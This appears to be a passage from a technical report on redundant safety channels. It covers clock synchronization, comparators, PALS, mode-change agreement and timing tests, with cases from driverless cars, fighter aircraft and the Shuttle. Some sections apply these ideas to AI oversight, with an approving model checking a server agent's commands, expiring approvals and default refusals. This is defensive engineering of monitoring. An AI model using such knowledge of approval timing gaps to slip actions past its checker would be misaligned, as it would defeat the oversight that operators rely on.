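Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of them, partly because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, the car would have hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo ran the simulations itself and assumed perfect sensors and a steady walking speed. However, a British research organization also tested the same car model with a moving dummy, and the car either avoided it or slowed substantially.

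The last backup was the operator, who was streaming a video on her phone. She looked down for most of the final six seconds and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. It named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. It also cited research showing that people are bad at watching for failures in an automated system and get worse as failures become rarer, which means that improving an AI can make its human backup slower to react.

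Uber resumed testing nine months later. It had moved its radars to another frequency, agreed with Volvo on rules for choosing between braking commands, and kept Volvo's system switched on. Its own system now kept an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it and no longer suppressed braking. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was testing at no more than 25 mph, which gave the system much more time to decide.

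### Ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The best evidence that an automatic takeover can save lives comes from aircraft with human pilots. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter that is about to fly into the ground. Such crashes cause 75% of F-16 pilot deaths (Weber, 2024, *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*). Auto GCAS uses satellite navigation and a stored terrain map to predict whether a recovery would still clear the ground. At the last moment, it rolls the aircraft level and pulls up.

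In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness during a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) developed the system with Lockheed Martin and NASA. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 13 pilots and 12 saves. Both counts come from the system's developers, and neither compares crash rates with and without it, but it is hard to see how an unconscious pilot would have survived otherwise. AFRL also says the system can prevent 98% of these crashes, which is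 a claim about its capability rather than a measured fall in deaths.

The designers of an automatic system that pulls an aircraft up before it hits the ground ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots therefore flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they felt they had to. From the results, the designers concluded that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up by then.

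Auto GCAS, which automatically steers an aircraft away from the ground, can wait until late to take over because the ground doesn't move, its shape is already mapped, and one simple manoeuvre usually avoids it. For low flying, pilots can also choose a setting with smaller safety margins, which causes fewer unnecessary takeovers but gives less protection.

### Why cars are harder

A driverless car has no map of the people around it. In *Synergistic Redundancy*, Bansal, Yu and colleagues (2022) write that nobody has yet been able to build a complete Simplex backup for a car without more or less copying the AI it is meant to protect against. They propose covering one hazard at a time, starting with obstacles ahead.

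The safety layer designed by Bansal and colleagues uses a conventional algorithm that detects obstacles without identifying them. The AI in the Tempe crash kept changing its classification of the woman, but a system only had to detect that something was there to avoid hitting her. The safety layer runs on separate hardware or in a protected part of the same computer, so a delay in the AI can't slow it down. It can also trip falsely, overriding the AI for an obstacle that would not have affected the planned route. The researchers tested the design only in simulation, and it does not cover collisions from the side.

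### When a car waits for a person

Some driverless cars request help from a person in uncertain situations, which adds a slow check that the car has to wait for. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote employee before they cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights that day. So many cars requested confirmation at once that some had to wait, and the delays added to the congestion.

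Waymo has about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for its whole fleet, the company said at a city hearing in March 2026 (CBS News, *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*). If each request takes 30 seconds, they can answer 140 a minute. If 160 arrive each minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After ten minutes, 200 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait almost a minute and a half. Although demand exceeds capacity by only a seventh, the delay keeps growing until demand falls.

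The power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). It therefore increased the need for remote help and weakened the connection that carried it. In its account, Waymo blames the number of requests and does not mention the network, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

CBS News cites 63 reported cases of cars stopped in junctions while waiting for instructions. SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026) reports that Waymo told a state hearing that the number of cars stalled by these delays was a trade secret. Nobody outside the company can therefore calculate how often confirmation failed.

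Emergency workers also had trouble reaching the company to get cars moved. City dispatchers called its hotline 31 times and once waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo response during storms topic of San Francisco hearing*. A city supervisor said stalled cars had hindered emergency vehicles on their way to the electrical substation where a fire had helped cause the power cut.

Waymo has since given its cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. This should shorten the queue of requests to remote staff in the next power cut, but the cars will also cross some junctions without a check they would previously have requested. Whether that is safer depends on how often the remote staff caught a real mistake, which Waymo does not report in its account.

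A stopped car can also endanger people elsewhere. In March 2026, a Waymo car stopped across a street in Austin, Texas, and forced an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting to reverse and take another route, according to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*. A car can't wait indefinitely either. After the fireworks in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, heavy traffic stranded dozens of Waymo cars, some of which ran out of power and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026).

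## Which designs keep channels independent without letting them fall out of step?

No design gives channels both full independence and perfect agreement. A shared time signal and exchanged data prevent false disagreements, but each also lets a fault in one channel affect another. A faulty clock can pull healthy clocks away from the right time, and a channel that averages its own reading with another's takes in half of the other's error. Designers therefore try to share only what the channels need to agree, and to limit the damage from a wrong time or message.

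### Synchronized clocks and a fixed timetable

Uncorrected clocks drift apart without limit. *Quasi-synchrony* (Bourke, 2018) gives the example of a Patriot missile battery that failed to intercept an incoming Scud in the 1991 Gulf War. The battery had been running for 100 hours, although its designers had planned for 14-hour missions. By then its timing error put its tracking off by 678 metres.

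When channels correct their clocks regularly, the largest difference between two clocks, which engineers call the precision, is the difference left after a correction plus the drift before the next one. For example, if two clocks drift apart by 50 microseconds per second, and a correction every second brings them to within 10 microseconds of each other, the precision is 60 microseconds.

A single master clock is the simplest reference, but if it fails, every channel is wrong at once. In a fault-tolerant scheme, each channel reads all the clocks, discards the most extreme readings and moves its own clock towards the average of the rest, so one bad clock has little effect. If the bad clock may show different times to different channels, the scheme needs at least four clocks, much as agreeing on a value takes four participants when one may send different values to the others.

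Correcting a clock can itself cause errors. In *PALS*, Sha, Al-Nayeem and colleagues advise speeding a clock up or slowing it down rather than resetting it, because a sudden jump distorts speed calculations. Suppose a vehicle moves 2 metres between two readings taken 100 ms apart. If its clock jumps back by 50 ms in that time, it will calculate a speed of 40 metres per second instead of 20.

In Hermann Kopetz's time-triggered architecture, computers have synchronized clocks, and each may use the network only in the time slots that a fixed schedule assigns to it. Steiner and Rushby (2011) explain in *TTA and PALS* that this schedule must be enforced because a faulty computer on an ordinary network can transmit constantly or on top of other computers' messages, which makes message delays unpredictable. A separate guardian therefore controls each computer's access to the network and blocks anything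 sent outside that computer's slots. One common type of aircraft network uses guardians that limit only how much each computer sends. This takes less planning, but the longest possible delay is generally greater.

Channels can fall out of step even when their clocks are accurate. If a message arrives just as a new cycle begins, a channel whose clock is slightly fast will count it in the new cycle, and the other channel will count it in the old one. Kopetz's remedy is to leave gaps between events, which he explained using trains. If trains run once an hour, up to five minutes early or late, someone whose watch is up to five minutes wrong can still tell which train is passing. If they run every 15 minutes, a train that passes at 2:08 by that watch could be the 2:00 or the 2:15.

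In the time-triggered architecture, channels count time in ticks longer than the precision, which is the largest difference between their clocks. Two channels may still give the same event timestamps that are one tick apart, so they can tell the order of two events only if the timestamps differ by at least two ticks. The schedule therefore places events either within one tick of each other or at least four ticks apart. With ticks of 100 microseconds, each burst of activity comes at least 400 microseconds after the previous one.

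This works for events that the computers produce themselves, but outside events, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, can happen at any time. The channels still have to exchange messages to agree on when a sensor detected her. They also share one schedule, so a mistake in it affects them all. A channel that runs late still counts as failed, as it did on the F-8.

### Acting as if the clocks were perfect

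Physically asynchronous, logically synchronous (PALS) systems tolerate small clock differences by following three rules that control when each channel sends and reads messages.

1. At the start of each period, it reads the messages that arrived during the previous period. It leaves later arrivals for the next period.
2. It computes its results and sends them, but not before a short waiting time H has passed since the period began.
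3. Every channel uses the same period T, which is long enough for each message to arrive before the receiver's next period starts.

Let ε be the most that any clock differs from the true time, so that two clocks can differ by 2ε. A message takes up to α to compute, waits up to q to enter the network, and then travels for between µmin and µmax. The conditions are

H = 2ε − µmin

T > 2ε + max(α + q, H) + µmax.

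The waiting time is necessary because a receiver whose clock is slow may still be in the previous period when the message arrives, and would then use the message one period too early. The period must be long enough for the opposite case, in which the sender's clock is slow and the message leaves as late as possible.

Suppose the driverless vehicle's channels need 80 ms to compute, as before, and their clocks are within 1 ms of the true time. Messages wait up to 3 ms and take 0.5 to 2 ms to travel. Each channel must then wait 1.5 ms before sending, and the period must be longer than 87 ms, which the vehicle's 100 ms cycle satisfies. Perfect clocks would require more than 85 ms, so clock error adds only 2 ms.

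Sha and colleagues prove that, if the limits hold, the channels go through exactly the same states as they would with perfect clocks. Their proof also assumes that the channels start in the right states and that the same inputs always produce the same result. A language model whose output is partly random violates the last assumption, and a backup that joins late may not start in the right state.

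Slow computing can also break the guarantee. If the vision software takes 110 ms even once, its message arrives a period late, and the receiver may mistake it for the next period's message because PALS does not require timestamps. Designers can allow for a worst case of 200 ms, but the period then has to exceed 207 ms, even if the software usually finishes in 60 ms.

Outside messages can also put channels out of step. Even with perfect clocks, a sensor's message may reach one channel just before a period ends and the other just after. PALS therefore sends outside messages through an input synchronizer, which collects them and forwards them to all channels at the start of its next period. This adds one period of delay, or 2 metres of travel at 20 metres per second. The synchronizer also gives the channels a common cause of failure, unless the designers make it redundant too.

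Sha and colleagues limit this drawback by using PALS only for decisions that channels have to make together, such as a change of mode. A computer that holds one engine at its set power can keep using its own clock. If the other engine fails, the computer maintains that power until the supervising control system sends a new setting.

Steiner and Rushby used a computer-checked proof to compare PALS with the time-triggered architecture. Both depend on the same assumptions about the network, including a guaranteed limit on message delay, so the choice between them is mostly practical. PALS still needs some kind of guardian.

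### Comparators that allow for separate clocks

Another approach is to leave the clocks uncorrected and calculate how far healthy channels can disagree. The computer scientist Paul Caspi saw it in use while consulting at Airbus, according to *Soundness of the Quasi-Synchronous Abstraction* (Baudart, Bourke and Pouzet, 2016). Crisys' *The Quasi-Synchronous Approach to Distributed Control System Design* (2000) traces it to older control systems made of networked analogue circuit boards. Halbwachs and Mandel (2006) describe two redundant channels of this kind in a safety component of a spacecraft that supplied the International Space Station.

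*Threshold and Bounded-Delay Voting in Critical Control Systems* (Caspi and Salem, 2000) describes a comparator that lets channels differ by up to a set limit on outputs that change smoothly, and disagree for up to a set time on yes-or-no outputs. The method assumes that each channel's cycle always lasts between Tmin and Tmax, and that each message takes between τmin and τmax.

Suppose the vehicle's cycles last between 99 and 101 ms and message delays vary by 4 ms. The latest readings from two channels can then differ in age by up to 105 ms. If the vehicle approaches a lorry at 20 metres per second, distance readings from two healthy channels can differ by up to 2.1 metres, so the comparator's tolerance must be at least 2.1 metres plus an allowance for sensor error.

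The channels call for braking after two readings in a row under 47 metres. One channel may take a reading just after the lorry comes within that distance and another 99 ms later. The other channel may take a reading just before that moment, so that its next two come 101 and 202 ms after it. The channels can then disagree for 103 ms, or 107 ms with the variation in delay. A comparator that checks every 20 ms can find six disagreements in a row between healthy channels, so it should declare a fault only on the seventh. It would take up to 140 ms to declare a lasting fault, and the vehicle would travel 2.8 metres in that time.

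These limits are better than guesses, but they cover only timing differences, not the small calibration errors that can make a disagreement last much longer. Variable computing time also makes the comparator slower. If the primary channel sometimes took 200 ms instead of 80, the allowance would grow by 120 ms.

Channels on separate clocks can also read a message twice or miss one completely. Bourke gives the greatest number of repeated or lost messages in a row as

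n = ⌈(Tmax + τmax − τmin) / Tmin⌉ − 1,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With the vehicle's figures, *n* is one. If cycles lasted between 60 and 200 ms, it would be three. A control law that adjusts the brakes continuously can usually tolerate an old reading. But if a channel misses the only message that announces a change of mode, it may stay in the wrong mode.

For a channel with memory, waiting longer may not help. *Time-robust discrete control over networked Loosely Time-Triggered Architectures*, by Caspi and Benveniste, gives an example in which two channels each raise a flag when an input turns on, unless the other's flag is already up. Once up, a flag stays up. With perfect clocks, both channels detect the input while both flags are down, so both raise their flags. With separate clocks, channel A may detect the input first and raise its flag. Channel B then finds A's flag up and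 leaves its own down permanently, even though neither channel is faulty and no rounding error is involved.

Their solution separates writing from computing without synchronizing the clocks. When one channel publishes its outputs, the slowest channel may take one full cycle and one message delay to notice. That channel then publishes its own outputs, which take another delay to arrive. The channel that published first must therefore wait for at least

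(2τmax + Tmax) / Tmin

of its own cycles, rounded up, before it computes. It then waits again before publishing, so that new values don't mix with old ones.

With cycles of 10 to 15 ms and delays of 5 ms, the first wait is three cycles and the second is two. A joint step therefore takes five cycles, or up to 75 ms, regardless of the number of channels. The counters run out even if a channel stops sending, so a failed channel cannot block the others. However, the channels decide less often and still have to read one another's outputs.

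The comparator also has to handle channels that are late rather than wrong. Designers usually have a voter compare values and a separate timer, called a watchdog, detect late messages. Aysan, Bate and colleagues combine the two in a single vote on value and time.

### Channels that meet only at the actuator

Channels keep the most independence if they exchange nothing and connect only where their commands take effect, as in the F-8's backup, REBUS. Baudart and colleagues mention redundant networks connected only at their voting units as a case where uncorrected clocks are appropriate. No channel can send another a bad reading, a wrong time or an incorrect record of the past. But if the channels' memories diverge, nothing brings them back into agreement, so the arrangement suits control laws as simple as those of REBUS.

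Some actuators don't need a comparator. A vehicle's brakes, for example, could apply the stronger of two braking requests. If one channel requests braking 40 ms before the other, the vehicle brakes 40 ms earlier, without having to determine which channel is working correctly. This rule fails if stronger braking is more dangerous, and designers cannot use it for steering, because neither left nor right is always safer. It also lets a single faulty channel stop the vehicle.

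Channels can also monitor one another without using one another's data to make decisions. *An ISO 13849 compatible Emergency Stop System* (Wen and Tan, 2026), a master's thesis with the Volvo Group, describes a prototype that does this. Its two channels run on different processors, and each reads the emergency stop button separately. Every 5 ms, each channel sends the other a 32-bit message containing the sender's status, a sequence number, a pattern that changes with that number, and a checksum for detecting errors. The receiver uses the message to detect faults but still makes its own decision about stopping.

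The sequence number lets the receiver detect a message that has frozen or repeated, even if the channels do not share a clock. But the number has only 256 values and starts again every 1.28 seconds, so the receiver also needs a time limit. The channels begin comparing their status only after both have finished starting up. Otherwise, the faster channel would declare the slower one faulty every time the system was switched on. After a fault, someone has to press a reset button, and the channel then repeats its start-up checks.

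This design limits how much wrong data from one channel can affect another, but a faulty message can still cause a false trip. The two processors are also on one chip, so a single hardware fault can affect both. Wen and Tan tested their system by introducing faults, but only on a laboratory prototype whose outputs were indicator lamps.

### Fixed output times and ordered messages

When computing time varies, designers can release each result at a fixed time instead of as soon as it is ready. In this method, called logical execution time, a task reads its inputs at one set time and publishes its output at another. Suppose vision software takes between 60 and 200 ms, depending on how crowded the road is. If it always publishes 200 ms after reading its cameras, its output is always the same age when released, so a comparator can match it with another channel's data from the same moment.

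The drawback is that every result is as old as the slowest one, 200 ms. At 20 metres per second, the vehicle moves 4 metres before it can use the result, even on an empty road. If the software takes longer than 200 ms, it has no valid result to publish, so the system needs a default.

Another method gives each message a timestamp and makes every receiver process messages in timestamp order, even if they arrive in a different order. A receiver cannot process a message immediately, because one with an earlier timestamp might still be on its way. It waits until its clock reads

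t + D + L + E,

where *t* is the time of the event that led to the message, D is the longest time the sender may take to send it, L is the longest network delay and E is the greatest difference between the clocks. With limits of 25, 5 and 1 ms, it waits until 31 ms after the event.

If the limits hold, the same inputs with the same timestamps are always processed in the same order. If a message arrives too late, the program can detect this from the timestamp and respond, instead of silently using the data in the wrong cycle. Designers can also choose shorter limits and accept occasional errors in exchange for a faster response.

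Menard, Goens and colleagues tested this method on an automatic brake assistant in *Achieving Determinism in Adaptive AUTOSAR* (2019). AUTOSAR, a group of companies that sets software standards for cars, had published the assistant as a demonstration program. One component sent a video frame about every 50 ms. Four more then received the frame, found the lane, detected vehicles in it and decided whether to brake.

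Each of these four components ran every 50 ms on its own timer and could store only one message per input. A new message overwrote the old one, even if the component had not read it yet. The component that detected vehicles needed both a frame and the lane found in that frame. If either was lost, the component could combine the lane from one frame with the image from another.

Menard and colleagues ran the program 20 times, with 100,000 frames in each run, and counted lost and mismatched data. On average, 5.60% of frames had an error, but the rate ranged from 0.018% in the best run to 22.25% in the worst. The program and computers were the same in every run, and the rate seemed to depend mainly on how the components' timers lined up when they started, which was difficult to control. An engineer who saw only the best run might have concluded that errors were very rare.

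Menard and colleagues then added timestamps and fixed time limits while leaving the components' calculations almost unchanged. The four components had limits of 5, 25, 25 and 5 ms, and each message between them was allowed 5 ms, for a total of 75 ms from the arrival of a frame to the braking decision. They report that this version ran correctly, but they estimated the limits instead of proving them and do not say how many frames they tested. AUTOSAR never intended the original program for real cars, so its error rate is weak evidence about vehicles on the road.

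The experiment used a programming model called reactors. Researchers at Berkeley, Dresden and elsewhere have since based Lingua Franca on this model. It is an open-source language for coordinating programs written in languages such as C and Python. When the programs run on several computers, developers can choose how to keep messages in order. A central coordinator can signal each program when it is safe to continue, but if the coordinator fails, all the programs can stop. Alternatively, each program can wait a calculated length of time, as in the brake assistant. This avoids the coordinator but depends on synchronized clocks and correct limits. Neither option makes an AI component correct or ensures that a language model gives the same answer twice.

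### Agreeing on a mode change before acting on it

The AFTI/F-16's channels tripped falsely because they switched modes at different moments. Channels can avoid this by agreeing on a switching time in advance.

1. One channel proposes a new mode and the cycle in which it should begin.
2. The others confirm that they can switch.
3. The proposing channel sends a go-ahead, and all of them switch in the chosen cycle.
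4. If a confirmation is missing, they all stay in the old mode.

Under PALS, each channel reads the other channels' messages one period after they are sent, so these steps take at least three periods. That is about 50 ms for a flight computer with a 16 ms period and 300 ms for the vehicle, which travels 6 metres in that time. The delay is acceptable for a change from motorway driving to town driving, but not for emergency braking, which each channel should be able to start alone.

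If the go-ahead gets lost, one channel may switch while the other does not. Requiring another confirmation does not solve this, because it can also be lost. Designers must therefore make sure a brief mismatch is harmless, for instance by widening the comparator's tolerance for a few cycles after a planned switch. If a faulty channel sends conflicting proposals, that is a Byzantine fault, and handling it takes more participants or signed messages.

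AI agents need something similar when their permissions change, because the agent's summary or the approving model's may omit that a permission was withdrawn. The system can store the current permissions in a list outside both summaries and number each version. The agent's command includes the number of the version it used, and the approving model does not judge the command until both models have the latest version. Both models then depend on that list, so a wrong entry could mislead them both.

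### Verdicts that expire

A verdict should expire when the data behind it becomes too old. Its lifetime has to start when the safety channel reads the data, not when it finishes checking. Otherwise a slow check would produce a verdict that looks new but describes an old situation. The system may act only if

time of reading + lifetime ≥ time now + time to act + clock error.

For the vehicle, a verdict's lifetime is the distance to spare divided by the closing speed. If an approved path leaves 8 metres to spare and the vehicle is closing on an obstacle at 20 metres per second, the verdict is valid for 400 ms. Suppose the primary channel needs 80 ms to plan, the monitor needs 100 ms to check and the brakes need 200 ms to respond. The total is 380 ms, so the vehicle can use the verdict. With only 6 metres to spare, the verdict would expire after 300 ms, before the brakes could respond.

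Expiry times work well for vehicles because distance changes at a limited speed, but a database record can change completely in an instant. If other programs change a record at random moments, once a minute on average, a verdict has to expire after 0.6 seconds to keep the chance of a change below 1%. The approving model needs five seconds, so every verdict would expire before the agent received it.

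Such actions need another check at the moment they happen, like the one Zheng and colleagues built into the database write. The vehicle can only approximate this, because its brake controller can compare an approved path with the newest radar reading but cannot keep the road from changing, as a database can by locking a record. A short gap always remains between the check and the action, and the safety margin has to cover it.

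### When no verdict arrives

A safe default makes a missing verdict count as a refusal. For example, the vehicle's AI may keep driving only while it receives new approvals, and the backup takes over when the last one expires. Similarly, the electrical contacts in Wen and Tan's emergency button stay closed until someone presses it, so a broken wire has the same effect as a press.

Designers have to apply this rule all the way to the actuator. In Wen and Tan's prototype, each channel sends one signal to request a stop and another to show that it is healthy. A channel that detects a fault in itself switches off both. Brakes would therefore have to check both signals, because a faulty channel and a clear road would look the same from the stop request alone.

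If a single late verdict triggers the default, false trips may be frequent. If a vehicle needs ten verdicts a second and one in 1,000 is late, it would brake unnecessarily about every 100 seconds. If each verdict stayed valid long enough to cover the next two, the vehicle would brake only when three in a row were late. If delays were independent, that would happen about once in three years of driving. But an overloaded computer tends to make many verdicts late in succession, so the real improvement could be far smaller. Longer-lasting verdicts also need a larger safety margin.

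Stopping is an unsafe default when the system cannot safely stay as it is, as with a car in a fast lane or a database that the server agent has taken offline for a repair. If one approval service fails, this default also stops every agent that depends on it, possibly including the agent that could repair the service.

In these cases, the safety channel should approve a fallback before the action begins. The vehicle can store a checked path to the road shoulder and follow it if no newer approval arrives. The agent can prepare commands that bring the old database back online, and the approving model can check them in advance. These fallbacks can also go out of date, so the system has to renew the vehicle's path constantly and check that the old database still works before using it.

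### The two systems from the beginning

A sensible design for the vehicle would give the braking channel its own radar, clock and power supply. It would share time with the primary channel only to label data, not to decide when to take readings. The braking channel could limit clock corrections to 100 microseconds per second. A wrong time signal would then take at least 100 seconds to shift its clock by 10 ms, and a large, lasting difference between the clock and the signal would reveal the fault.

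The brakes would apply the stronger of the two channels' braking requests, so the vehicle could stop without the channels having to agree. The channels would agree in advance on changes of driving mode. The primary channel's plans would expire, and the vehicle would always have a checked path to a safe stopping place. The braking channel could still stop for an empty cardboard box when the primary channel would not, because that disagreement comes from what each channel recognizes, not from timing.

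The server agent needs version numbers more than synchronized clocks. The approving model should read the servers' logs itself, and its approval should cover one exact command and list the facts that justify it. The database should check those facts and the current permissions when it carries out the command. If no verdict arrives, the system should block new work but let the agent finish returning to normal operation if that return was already approved. This design makes the two models less independent, because both rely on the database to check correctly. The tradeoff is probably worthwhile, since a short, fixed check is much easier to test than either model.

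| Method | What it assumes | Failure it prevents | Cost to independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-tolerant clocks and a fixed schedule | Enough healthy clocks, limited drift and a working guardian | Channels acting at different times, and one channel blocking the network | All channels share a schedule and influence one another's clocks |
| PALS | Limited clock error, computing time and message delay | Channels using different messages in the same period | Shared time, exchanged messages and often a shared input synchronizer |
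| Comparator limits based on timing | Limits on cycle length and delay, and stable control laws | False trips caused by ordinary skew | Little, but the comparator can disconnect a channel |
| Separate writing and computing phases | Limits on cycle length and delay | Lasting disagreement caused by the order of messages | Channels have to read one another's outputs |
| Comparison only at the actuator | Simple control laws and few modes | One channel corrupting another's data or clock | Very little, apart from the shared actuator |
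| Fixed output times | A reliable limit on computing time | Skew caused by variable computing time | Channels share a timetable |
| Timestamp order | Limits on sending time, delay and clock error | Lost, mismatched or wrongly ordered data going unnoticed | Shared time or a central coordinator |
| Agreed mode changes | Messages arrive, and the change can wait | False trips when channels switch separately | One channel can delay or prevent another's change |
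| Expiring verdicts | Conditions change at a limited rate | Action based on an old approval | Shared time, or sequence numbers and a time limit |
| Checking again at the moment of action | Someone has listed the facts that matter | Changes between approval and action | Channels rely on the same final check |
| Default when no verdict arrives | The default is safe in the current situation | Unchecked action after a safety channel fails | A failed safety channel can stop the primary channel |

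## How can timing faults be found before the system is used?

Engineers can find many timing faults by deliberately varying the timing between channels during tests. They can also use software to search every possible order of events in a simplified model of the system. Both methods can miss faults, and a long run of tests without a failure is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

### Why two test programmes missed their faults

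The AFTI/F-16 fighter and the Space Shuttle both went through long ground tests, yet important timing faults appeared only in flight or on the launch pad.

On the AFTI/F-16, engineers at first could not set the timing skew between the three computers and did not measure it. Regenie and colleagues report that the exact test condition therefore varied from one test to the next. When a fault appeared, the engineers had to repeat the test until it happened again. They had studied skew early on, but only to choose the comparators' tolerances. The gains in the control laws changed with the flight condition, so the worst skew did too, and the number of cases discouraged the engineers from looking for it. They added a way to adjust the skew only after several failures in flight.

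According to Mackall, the project had accepted the risk that skew would make several channels fail together, and this happened on flight 44. Slightly different air data gave the computers different starting values for their running totals. Their commands diverged, and each computer declared the other two failed. The analogue backup should then have taken over, but the designers had ruled out two simultaneous failures, so the software did not select it. The pilot could not reset the system and landed safely with one computer in control. The aircraft never switched to its backup, but that record is less reassuring because the backup should have taken over on this flight.

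One correction also passed extensive simulations and then failed in flight. After a false trip, programmers had made the three computers vote on the position of a software switch so that all would use the same control law. On the first flight that repeated the manoeuvre, the computers reported a failure again because the program still used the old, unvoted value. Mackall blames the random skew and the lack of sensor noise in the simulation. Without noise, the three computers' readings were presumably too similar for the unvoted values to differ.

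The Shuttle's testers usually began simulations from a saved restart point, because starting all the computers from scratch was expensive. This skipped the moment when the error arose. Garman adds that even a full start would have revealed the error only in a laboratory that had an accurate model of the telemetry system or ran the primary and backup software together. With a 1 in 67 chance of the error at each start, ten suitable starts would have had a 14% chance of producing it, and a 95% chance would have required 200.

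The error apparently occurred in a laboratory about four months before the flight. Garman explains that such an event is easy to dismiss because the testers cannot repeat it and can't rule out a quirk of the laboratory or a problem that another software change had already fixed.

### Tests that control the timing

These cases suggest that test equipment should let testers set the skew between channels. For the driverless vehicle, testers could start the braking channel's cycle anywhere from 0 to 100 ms after the primary's, and let the skew drift slowly in other runs. If they record the skew in every run, they can recreate a failure instead of waiting for it to happen again. The F-8's engineers measured how long its computers took to synchronize and how far apart in time they were afterwards.

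Testers should also start the whole system from cold, switch the channels on in different orders, and restart each channel while the other is running. On the F-8, engineers ran stress tests with sequences of operations that designers often overlook. Most of the problems they found concerned recovery after a restart.

Testers can place equipment between the channels to delay, drop, repeat or reorder messages. For the server agent, they could hold back the approving model's verdict while another program changes the folder. They have to time the change to fall within that gap, because changes made at random times rarely fell within such a gap in the database tests by Zheng and colleagues.

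Some faults appear only under a heavy load or after a long wait. In ground tests of HiMAT, the remotely piloted aircraft, data from the ground arrived so fast that receiving it kept the onboard computer from critical tasks. Another fault involved a counter that measured how long a radio failure had lasted. The counter eventually passed its maximum and restarted from zero, so a permanent failure looked intermittent. A test that stopped as soon as the computer declared the failure would have missed this.

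These tests have to run the primary and safety channels together. Mackall points out that testing the AFTI/F-16's hardware alone could not have found its false failures, because the software declared them, and neither could testing the software alone, because it followed its specification. Similarly, testing an approving model on a list of saved commands can measure its judgement, but not whether its verdicts arrive in time.

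To test a takeover, testers also have to give the backup the input that stopped the primary. Simply switching off the primary does not reveal a fault that the input triggers in both. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) describes an outage at NATS, which provides air traffic control in Britain. An action triggered a hidden fault that shut down the primary flight server. The secondary server ran the same software and shut down too. The outage affected up to 1,900 flights.

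Near misses are also worth recording. If a comparator declares a fault after seven disagreements in a row, and two healthy channels reach six during a test, the channels pass, but one more disagreement would have triggered a false fault.

### Why nobody can test every combination

The number of possible tests multiplies with each condition that testers vary. The AFTI/F-16 had eight main modes, which allow 56 changes from one mode to another. Suppose testers try each change at 100 combinations of speed and altitude, and vary the skew of two computers relative to the third in steps of 0.1 ms, or about 156 steps per 15.625 ms cycle. If each test takes ten seconds, the totals are as follows.

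| What the tests cover | Number of tests | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every mode change | 56 | 9 minutes |
| The same at 100 flight conditions | 5,600 | 16 hours |
| The same at 156 skews of one computer | 873,600 | 101 days |
| The same at 156 skews of a second computer | 136 million | 43 years |

These figures leave out submodes, sensor noise and lost messages. Mackall said it was impossible to test every time relationship between the computers, and estimated that conventional testing of the system would have taken a decade.

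Testers can instead try 20 random combinations of skew for each of the 5,600 cases, which would take 13 days. For any one case, they would have an 88% chance of finding a fault that occurs at a tenth of the combinations, but only an 18% chance if it occurs at a hundredth of them. It makes sense to add tests where theory predicts the largest disagreements, such as during fast manoeuvres, at high gains and close to the thresholds between modes.

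### Searching every order of events

A model checker is a program that searches every state a simplified model of a system can reach. It either confirms that a required property holds in all of them or produces a counterexample, a sequence of steps that violates the property. It can cover every possible skew between the channels because the model lets either channel run next at any point.

*A Methodology for the Design and Verification of Globally Asynchronous/Locally Synchronous Architectures* (Miller, Whalen and colleagues, 2005) applies this method to a flight guidance system, which calculates pitch and roll commands for an autopilot. The system has a left and a right channel on separate clocks. Normally one leads while the other stands by, and a pilot can swap them by pressing a switch. The leading channel switches to standby when it detects that the other has changed from standby to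 leading.

The model checker found a sequence that left both channels leading permanently.

1. The left channel is leading. The pilot presses the switch, and the right channel takes the lead.
2. The left channel detects this and stands down.
3. The pilot quickly presses the switch again, and the left channel takes the lead back.
4. The right channel has not run since it took the lead. When it runs again, it finds the left channel leading, as it did before. It has missed the change, so it does not stand down.

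Miller and colleagues prevented this by adding an acknowledgement, so that a channel cannot take the lead again until both channels agree on the previous swap. The model checker then proved that exactly one channel leads, except for at most one communication cycle, which is the time a message needs to arrive and take effect. They wrote that they probably would not have found the error without automated checking.

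The proof rests on several assumptions:

- the model includes only the logic for choosing the active channel, without the sensors or control laws;
- messages may take any length of time, and some may be lost, but communication eventually gets through;
- both channels start at the same moment and in matching states;
- in the version that includes failures, at most one channel has failed at a time.

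That version also allows neither channel to be active for up to one communication cycle. Engineers still have to work out how many milliseconds this is and whether the aircraft can tolerate it. *Verification of quasi-synchronous systems with Uppaal* analyzes the same example using a model checker for real-time systems, which can represent clocks and time limits.

An analysis that assumes the parts start together would miss an error like the Shuttle's. Steiner, Rushby and colleagues (2004) examined start-up itself in *Model Checking a Fault-Tolerant Startup Algorithm*. They described how a faulty part could behave towards the others and used a model checker to try the possibilities, instead of relying on engineers to imagine the worst failures.

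A proof about a design also doesn't guarantee that programmers implement it correctly. Voting on the AFTI/F-16's software switch was a sound idea, but the program used the wrong value.

### When a channel is a neural network

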